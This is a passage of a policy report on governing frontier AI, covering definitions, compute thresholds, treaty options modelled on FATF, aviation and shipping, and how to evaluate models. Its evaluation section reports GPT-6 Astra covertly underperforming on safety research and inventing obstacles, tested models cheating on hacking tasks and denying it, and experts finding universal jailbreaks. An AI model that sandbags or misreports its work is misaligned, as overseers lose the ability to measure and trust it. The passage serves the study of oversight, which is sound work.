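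The American bill's looser definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet it. The British definition is much harder to meet, but officials might not know that a system had met it until it was too late to act.

A drafter can also ban particular things instead of a whole class of system. The Red Lines campaign asks governments to agree on such bans, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, and more than 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, have signed. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and the governments' talks have not produced a list of bans. The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none, so the signatures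 show support for having red lines but not for any particular one.

Some of the examples concern uses, such as mass surveillance, and would mainly bind deployers and end users. Others concern a system's behaviour, such as copying itself without permission, and would bind developers. The OECD site's article stresses that officials must be able to test whether a line has been crossed. Self-copying is fairly easy to recognise, but "power-seeking" is much harder because it could include a persuasive answer or a request for more computing time to complete a harmless task.

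### Computing power as a threshold

Most existing thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Legal texts should not confuse this with FLOPS, which usually means operations per second and measures a machine's speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

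A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

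Under the formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations. That is almost ten times the European threshold of 10^25 and just below the Californian threshold of 10^26. Another 4 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, about 4% more, would bring the total to 10^26. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use.

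*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds as an indirect but practical measure of risk, because computing power is essential to frontier training, officials can count it, and they can act early. The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of estimates, in which the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Applied to the example, those rates give the following amounts of compute for an equally capable model:

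| Time from now | If the need falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 9.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| 3 years | 3.6 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^20 |

After just over two years at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the fast rate, a developer could match the model while staying under the European line. Nobody knows whether a 60-fold yearly gain could last for three years, so the bottom right-hand figure is an extreme case. But if a treaty took three years to negotiate and ratify, even the slow rate would let a developer match the model under that line before the treaty took effect.

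Whether to lower the computing-power threshold depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to cover every model with a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and it will eventually cover many small developers. The threshold may instead have to rise if the rule is meant to cover only the most capable current models, because the leading companies will train with more computing power. Unless the parties state the purpose in the treaty, they will argue about every revision.

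These figures also don't measure the price of using a model, which is falling too. That price depends on chips, electricity, competition and how much computation each answer takes, so a fall in it is the wrong basis for updating a training threshold.

A model can also gain capability from the computing power it uses when it answers, called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes several attempts at each answer. The paper finds that every existing regime it reviews counts training compute and none imposes duties based on inference.

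### Capability and company size

Under a capability threshold, a model is covered if it can do certain things, such as break into a well-defended network without help. This is closer to what worries governments, and it covers a dangerous model however little it cost to train. But a developer can't know for certain before training whether the rule will apply, and somebody has to test the model. Results also vary from one run to the next, as Anthropic found when it replayed its Claude incidents. Under SB 53, large developers set their own capability thresholds, so two companies could set different ones and both comply.

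A developer's size is the easiest criterion to check, because companies keep accounts of their revenue. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model above the compute line and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million before the bill passed. Smaller developers above the compute line still have to publish basic information about their models and report critical incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models were then above that line.

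A revenue test spares start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no product would be exempt from the heavier duties, and a state laboratory that sells nothing might be too. SB 53 itself says that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

An international rule should use each measure for the purpose it suits best. Planned training compute can determine when a developer must notify its government, test results can trigger the expensive duties, and company size can determine how much paperwork those duties involve. A developer whose model has failed a test for dangerous capabilities should never be exempt from those duties because of its size.

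### Hard cases

A rule that starts at release would never apply to a model kept for internal use, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A compute threshold would cover such a model if the duty began with training, and a revenue threshold would cover a company of OpenAI's size. A capability threshold would rely on the company's own staff to test the model, since outsiders cannot test a model they don't know about. Officials could compare the computing power a company has bought with the models it has declared. ControlAI's draft would supply some of that information by requiring designated suppliers to record who their customers are, how much computing power they use and, where known, why. If large amounts of computing power remained unexplained, or an incident involved an undeclared model, the remedy would be to start the duty when training begins or at the first extensive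 internal use.

Thresholds based on training compute may not cover people who modify open-weight models after release. Someone could download a model and train it to stop refusing to help with hacking. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). SB 53 counts the original training run when classifying the modified model, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover the person who modified the model, and that person would probably fall below a revenue threshold too. A capability threshold would apply to the new version once someone tested it.

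A regulator could periodically download the most popular modified versions and test them. If one could do something dangerous that the developer's published assessment had ruled out, the coverage line would have failed. Revising the line would help only with future models, but it could require the original developer to test how its model behaves after cheap fine-tuning before publishing the weights. The American bill's phrase "can easily be modified" reflects the same reasoning. The modifier's own obligations are a separate question about how to divide responsibility.

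Small models can also gain abilities from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the student can keep much of the teacher's performance, so its abilities no longer reflect the computation used to train it. By the formula above, a student with 20 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which is a 400th of the earlier example and far below both thresholds. Training the student wouldn't bring even a large company under most of SB 53, because most of the law applies only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests.

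A training-compute threshold may need revising if a model below it scores as well on dangerous tasks as models above it. The rules could add a teacher model's training compute to that of any student model trained on its outputs, but that would also cover thousands of harmless students, such as a small model that only sorts emails. It would be better to let the regulator designate individual models based on test results, as the European Commission can.

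A military model could exceed every threshold and still not be covered, because states usually exempt military systems, as the EU did in its AI Act. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. ControlAI's draft, however, has no military exemption, and its bans bind the Crown, including the armed forces. This is consistent with the draft's definition, since a system able to subvert the army would be no safer if the army owned it.

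States with large military programmes are unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in them, so a treaty with no military exemption might lose the signatures it needs most. A broad exemption would let a government take a frontier laboratory outside the rules by putting it under the defence ministry. Other governments might see only indirect signs of this, such as a company that stops declaring new models after winning defence contracts, or an incident that its government refuses to explain. A narrower exemption would cover only models built and used solely for military purposes, so a general-purpose model that the armed forces also bought would remain subject to all the civilian rules. States could promise to apply the same tests to exempt models themselves, using evaluators with security clearance, though other parties would have to take much of this on trust.

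### Who can move the line

Someone must have the power to make these repairs. In Europe, the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, without passing a new law. California's legislators considered letting the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but later removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and advise the legislature. It must favor definitions that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can check. This leaves the decision to elected politicians, but a threshold can be years out of date by the time they vote.

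LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from a legal research institute, recommends that a competent body with enough resources conduct regular, predictable reviews using a fixed procedure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes a standing panel of experts. In a treaty, states could put the numerical thresholds in an annex that such a body can amend quickly. Each parliament would then have to accept that people it did not appoint could decide which of its country's companies the rules cover.

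## Choosing the legal form and the forum

Once a government knows which developers it wants to cover, it has to choose a kind of agreement and a forum for negotiating it. These choices affect which states can block the rules, how soon they take effect, and whether officials can correct an outdated compute threshold within months or have to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve the change.

### What existing international law can do

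Some international law already applies to AI, although states wrote it for other purposes. For example, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to all weapons, whatever their technology, according to an article on the legal website Just Security.

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the warnings from technology companies' leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, once the US State Department's chief lawyer, and other specialists began a similar effort during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their group, the Oxford Process, published statements on how existing law protects health care, elections and infrastructure from cyber operations. More than 100 leading figures in the field signed each statement, and the group plans to take up AI, according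 to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Koh said the lawyers acted because the groups developing norms for cyber operations had reached a stalemate. The statements are not binding, but a government can use them to frame a complaint.

A 1949 ruling by the International Court of Justice is relevant to the incidents of summer 2026. The court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a French public hospital, and the US government knew and did nothing, France could complain under this rule today. But France would have to show what the US government knew, which could be difficult, since OpenAI itself took days in July 2026 to learn that its agents were responsible. The rule also doesn't specify what a developer must test beforehand.

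Agreeing on how such rules apply to new technology can take a long time. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a UN group of government experts first met to discuss cyberspace in 2004 and produced 11 norms in 2015. These norms, which include a version of the 1949 rule, are still voluntary.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

States have already written one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that countries outside Europe can join.

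Parties to the convention must keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks. Under Article 16, they have to require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate".

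The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that Norway and the EU will apply the obligations to private companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine will take other measures. A developer could therefore have different duties in two countries that both comply with the convention.

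Article 3 lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, provided they respect international law. It excludes national defence entirely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across its sample and points out that governments often regulate military AI through documents they do not publish.

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, so it was not in force. In a leaflet, the Council of Europe counts all G7 members as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. The United States signed in September 2024, under Joe Biden, and China has not signed.

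The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, and four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three members. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins when these conditions are met. If the fifth ratification met them on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

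Even then, it would not provide an evaluation regime for frontier developers. It has no compute or capability threshold, no common tests and no pass mark, and it gives evaluators no right to enter a laboratory. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue that a test whose agents break into other people's computers falls within that exception, but a developer needs to know its duties before the test begins. The parties could negotiate a protocol on frontier models, but neither the United States nor China belongs to the organisation in which they would negotiate it.

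### Five possible routes

A government that wants more than this has five main options.

| Route | Who must consent | What binds developers | How fast it can start and change | If the US or China stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework convention with protocols | Each state, once for the convention and again for each protocol | National laws that carry out a protocol | Usually years to start; slow to change unless a majority can amend the details | The treaty can still start, but does not bind the absent country |
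| Inspecting agency | Each state, which must also accept inspections | National law, checked by the agency | Usually years to start; its board can change some procedures quickly | Inspectors cannot enter the absent country |
| Standards body that assesses regulators | The governments that found it; no treaty needed | National law, with trade limits on countries that fail | Months to start; members can change standards at a meeting | Members can still assess the country's laws and limit trade, at a cost to themselves |
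| Political compact | The leaders who adopt it | Only the laws that each country then passes | At once, though national laws take longer; leaders can change it at a later summit | The absent country's developers get no new duties at home |
| Agreement between the US and China | Those two governments | Each country's own law | As soon as both agree; both must agree to any change | There is no agreement |

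Singapore has suggested a framework convention modelled on the UN's approach to climate change. States signed the climate convention in 1992, but its Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for wealthy countries, did not take effect until 2005. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a formal treaty, which would be a serious obstacle for an AI treaty too.

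The treaties on the ozone layer are a more encouraging precedent. States agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which took effect in 1989. A two-thirds vote of its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all parties, including those that voted against them. An AI protocol could use the same method to change a compute threshold. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) mention in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that American industry is thought to have supported the Montreal Protocol partly because it wanted foreign competitors under the same rules, as the AI companies' employees do now.

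The usual model for an inspecting agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI's leaders proposed an equivalent for AI in 2023 and the UN secretary-general backed the idea, but within a year the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China later announced, has 38 member countries and is meant to help developing countries innovate and use AI, a quite different purpose from inspecting laboratories.

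The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. An AI agency would also have to inspect the leading powers themselves, whereas under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the IAEA has to verify the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. If the agency followed the IAEA's procedure, it would refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action.

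Leaders can adopt a political compact, such as the Manchester Compact that Britain wants, quickly and without ratification, but its effect depends entirely on what they do afterwards. In 2021 all of UNESCO's member states at the time, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, but Perfil describes their follow-through as uneven. The White House's accord with AI companies is voluntary, although it includes outside auditors and independent board oversight. Trump called its pledges "morally binding", according to The Indian Express.

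An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures and could still reach most frontier development. The two countries have about 75% and 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so a deal between them would cover about 90% of it. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, doubts that they are ready for a full treaty, because they do not yet agree on which AI risks are the most serious. Singer prefers narrower cooperation, but warns that a deal limited to what they can agree on today could become obsolete as the technology changes. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they could agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other.

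A deal between the United States and China would give a French hospital no rights and France no say in changing it. Such a deal can also end abruptly if one side leaves. In 2002 the United States left its 1972 treaty with Moscow on missile defences after giving six months' notice, and the treaty ended.

### A body that assesses national regulators

Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in Foreign Affairs (3 December 2026) that there is little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but that governments could set up a standards body within months. The body would write safety standards for member states to put into their own laws. It would then certify the countries that met the standards, name those that did not, and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries.

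In Trager's examples, the standards could forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could require outside monitoring and safety evaluations, but no international inspector would enter a company. They could also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and only if people could stop the process.

The 2023 paper, with Trager as lead author, explains this "jurisdictional certification" in more detail. In one version, a country would be certified only if it required a licence for training frontier models. The threshold might be 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's current one. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. The international body would check that the country had these laws and could enforce them. Countries too small to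 run a testing agency could ask the body to monitor their companies.

Each national regulator would inspect its own country's companies, so no company would have to show its methods to foreign officials. The paper concedes that this doesn't fully protect secrets. To set a sensible compute threshold, for instance, the international body might need to know how efficient the newest training methods are, and a state might refuse to share that information.

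### How the financial model works

Both proposals draw on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards, according to Trager. It puts pressure on a country in stages:

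1. Experts from other countries compare its laws with FATF's 40 recommendations. They also judge whether the laws work, using 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually take money away from criminals.
2. A country with poor results normally gets about a year to correct the worst problems.
3. If it makes too little progress, FATF's members can put it on the "grey list". The country agrees to an action plan with deadlines and reports on its progress.
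4. When the country has completed the plan, a team visits to check that the reforms are real. FATF then removes it from the list.
5. FATF puts the most dangerous cases on its "black list" and calls on countries to apply stricter checks to transactions with them, and sometimes further restrictions.

FATF cannot fine anyone, so most of the pressure on countries comes from banks. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined billions of dollars and lose the partners it needs to process dollar payments. Many banks therefore stop dealing with black-listed countries. Grey-listed countries face higher costs and lose investment.

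For AI, members would apply the pressure through trade. They could refuse products and services whose supply chains run through a poorly regulated country, and they could stop selling that country what it needs to build AI. Trager notes that the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory, while Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials for making chips.

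States often hesitate to punish one another because each would rather leave the burden to someone else. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a member only if it has already written trade restrictions into its own law, so that they apply automatically unless politicians act to stop them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would be harder to start, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

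These restrictions would probably have to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Its judges would consider how important the aim was, how much the restriction helped to achieve it, how much trade it blocked and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think well-designed restrictions would pass. An agreed international standard would make it harder to claim that a country had invented a safety rule to protect its own companies.

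Shlomit Wagman argues in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. The comparison is good for how an AI standards body would assess governments, but weaker for how it would punish them. A bank can usually see which country a payment comes from, but a customs officer cannot see which model wrote the code inside a product. Much of the Financial Action Task Force's power also comes from banks' need for dollars, and so from the United States. An AI standards body might have to use trade restrictions against the United States itself, whose models its members want to buy.

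Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The absence of foreign inspectors removes one likely American objection, but not the administration's broader complaint about letting other countries set rules for American companies.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a way to start without the United States. In their plan, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would jointly require testing before release and independent audits for access to their markets. An American developer might accept that to keep its customers. The threat of losing market access would have less effect on Chinese open-weight models, which already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, because people can download them without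 buying anything. The Indian Express warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and encourage China to form a rival bloc with its own standards.

### How aviation and shipping rules change

Governments can keep technical rules current without negotiating a new treaty each time, as they do through the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization. Both are UN agencies founded by treaty, and both assess governments instead of inspecting companies.

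At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), expert panels draft a new standard and member states comment on it. The ICAO Council, a group of states that the members elect, can then adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A country that cannot or will not follow it has to tell the others how its rules differ. The process takes about two years on average.

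The International Maritime Organization (IMO) treaty of 1960 on safety at sea required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment explicitly. Too few ever did, so the amendments adopted over the following years did not take effect. The 1974 version therefore reversed the rule, and an amendment now takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

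An AI treaty could likewise treat silence as consent when its members change a compute threshold. But two years may be too slow, because a threshold could be outdated within months at the fastest estimated rate of progress in training efficiency. Trager notes that FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It could act this quickly because its standards are not treaty law and no parliament had to approve them, although each country still had to change its own law.

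Aviation and shipping rules have force because other countries enforce them. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator does not. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. Ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short of the IMO's rules. A similar AI rule would let France, for example, refuse a model because it did not trust the developer's national regulator, without having to prove the model was dangerous.

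### Good laws and weak enforcement

Trager argues that the body could easily verify whether a country had adopted the standards, because laws are public. For example, it could learn whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents by reading American laws and executive orders, without sending inspectors. But a country could pass good laws to earn its certificate and then fail to enforce them.

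An assessor who reads only a country's statutes can confirm that a duty exists but not that it is enforced, and so may give the country too much credit. In 2021, the US Congress met a long-standing demand of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) by requiring many companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them. In March 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the requirement against American companies.

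FATF's record shows the same gap on a larger scale. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody can say with confidence how much crime the laws have prevented.

This is why FATF judges results separately from laws, and an AI body would need to do so too. It could ask how many of a regulator's staff can test a frontier model, whether the regulator has ever delayed a release, and how quickly developers report incidents to it. But it would have much less evidence than FATF. Banks file huge numbers of reports on suspicious payments, whereas a country might have two frontier developers and no reported incidents all year, which could mean either that its rules worked or that its regulator didn't look for incidents.

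Trager's suggestion that the body also collect data from companies that supply computing power would help here. If a regulator knew of two large training runs in its country and the cloud companies' data showed five, the regulator would have to explain the difference. But some developers own their data centres, so the body would need data from those developers too.

The members must also be willing to act on a bad result. FATF's members suspended Russia in 2023 after its invasion of Ukraine but did not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist it, because listing requires consensus. An AI body with the same rule could probably list a small country that sheltered a reckless developer, but it would struggle to list the United States or China. It should therefore publish its assessments even when the members cannot agree on a penalty.

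### Starting at the G20

Britain can use more than one route. The Korea Times describes a path from voluntary pledges and independent evaluation to binding rules and an international enforcement body. The Indian Express proposes a layered system, with national laws and incident reports for the whole industry and an inspecting agency for only the most capable systems.

FATF's history suggests how a political compact could lead to something stronger. G20 leaders could use a paragraph of the Manchester Compact to found a standards body, name the risks it would cover and set a deadline for its first standards. Trager and colleagues recommended that states agree on the structure of such a body within six months of a summit. Britain could look for early members at the next global AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, five months before the G20 leaders meet.

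The United States and China both belong to FATF, ICAO and the IMO, and FATF has assessed the regulators of both. Britain could therefore ask them to accept a kind of scrutiny they already know, which may be easier than asking them to admit foreign inspectors to their laboratories. They may still object that frontier AI matters more to their security than banking or aviation does.

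## Testing a model before and after release

A treaty that requires every frontier developer to test its models could still change very little, because a developer can meet a vague requirement with an easy test. The agreed standards therefore also have to specify what the test involves. A thorough evaluation has nine steps, and developers can cut corners at any of them.

| Step | Evidence it should produce | What a weak version looks like |
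|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harms | A written account of who could do what damage with the model, and what damage it could do unprompted | One overall "safety score" |
| 2. Fix the thresholds | Dated, specific results that would trigger a restriction | A judgement made after seeing the scores |
| 3. Obtain access | A record of the version tested, the protections in force and anything the evaluators could not see | A few days with the public product |
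| 4. Measure best performance | Success rates over many attempts with good tools and a large budget, plus transcripts | One attempt at each task, with scores only |
| 5. Test the safeguards | The time and skill that experts needed to get past them | A fixed list of bad requests |
| 6. Examine the model as an agent | Logs of its actions over long tasks with realistic tools | Asking the model what it would do |
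| 7. Review security and internal use | Logs of how staff and agents use the model inside the company, and checks on the test environment | Reading the company's policies |
| 8. Decide | Written reasons that tie each result to its threshold | "The risk is low", with no sign of what would have changed the answer |
| 9. Retest | Fresh results after each change on an agreed list | A retest whenever the developer thinks one worthwhile |

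### What a harmless result can mean

If an evaluator asks a model to break into a simulated hospital network and the model does not succeed, it may lack the skill, it may have the skill but refuse, or a filter outside the model may have blocked the request. The score would be the same in each case, but how long the result will hold depends on the reason.

If the model cannot do the task, nobody who obtains it can use it for that, at least until someone gives it better tools or trains it further. If it can but refuses, the protection depends on how people ask, and someone who modifies the model may be able to train the refusal away. If an outside filter blocks the task, the protection exists only where the filter is running, so it does not cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

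Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable's filters block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and Anthropic answers those requests with an older model instead. Approved organisations can use Mythos, which has looser filters. A regulator would therefore have to test each form's filters separately, but a finding that the model lacks some skill would apply to both.

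Evaluators can easily mistake a model's unwillingness for inability. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when working on safety research, sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as improving AI capabilities or as safety research. It met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria under the first description and about 10% under the second. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. One of the researchers thought it probably found the tasks dubious and avoided refusing openly, and said they had no evidence of a strategy. Still, an evaluator who had run only the safety version would have underestimated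 what the model could do.

### Harms, thresholds and access

Evaluators can only look for harms they have thought of. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI also tests for failures of behaviour, such as getting round restrictions, misleading users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. These lists go out of date. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some staff use a model built for very long tasks, then saw failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited use.

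Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it could stand in for the rare experts whose skills are the bottleneck in developing new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second.

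For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had specialists work with the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model was below the second threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also on thezvi, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed it. A binding rule could specify that score, and who awards it, before the trial starts.

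Even a numerical threshold needs a rule about uncertainty. One of Anthropic's measures of automated AI research is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it had not. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as threefold, though this was for a stronger internal model. The central estimate is just below the threshold and the upper one is well above it, so the rule has to state which estimate counts. Thresholds may also need correcting. In August, Anthropic revised its thresholds for both automated research and new weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A treaty should allow such corrections but apply the old threshold to any model already in testing, so that a developer can't change the threshold after seeing the results.

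What evaluators can learn depends on what the developer lets them use:

- **The public product** shows how the safeguards treat an ordinary customer, but it can hide what the model is able to do.
- **The model without its safeguards**, or a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, lets evaluators measure capability.
- **Reasoning text and full logs** help them see whether the model cheated or suspected a test.
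- **Training data, internal activity and checkpoints**, which are copies saved during training, help them learn how a behaviour arose and detect things the model does not write down.
- **Staff, monitoring systems and records of internal use** let them check what has happened inside the company.

Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, is using most of these at OpenAI to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi). The first is that training did not reward models for working against their developers, which Apollo could not check without training records. The others are that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

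Evaluators also need to record which version of a model they tested. METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Mistaking that version for the released one would overstate the risk, but if the early version had been weaker, the same mistake would make the released model look safer than it is.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

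Zero Energy, AISI's hardest capability test so far, simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, gave each model a machine on the network but no login for the company's systems, and told it to take administrative control of the research computers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

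The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on them. They are a floor for the models' skill on this network, but not for their chances against a real company. Nobody was defending the simulated network, AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

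The test took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time the test was run. Once the leading models always pass a test, it can no longer measure further improvement. In May, AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and Narayan told Parliament that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. A treaty should therefore fund new tests rather than specify particular ones, which would soon make it out of date.

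Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Evaluators have to read the transcripts to know whether a model solved the problem or found the answer elsewhere.

A useful way to measure safeguards is by how much effort an attacker needs to get past them. The time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A statement that testers found no serious jailbreak therefore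 means little unless it includes the number of hours they spent looking.

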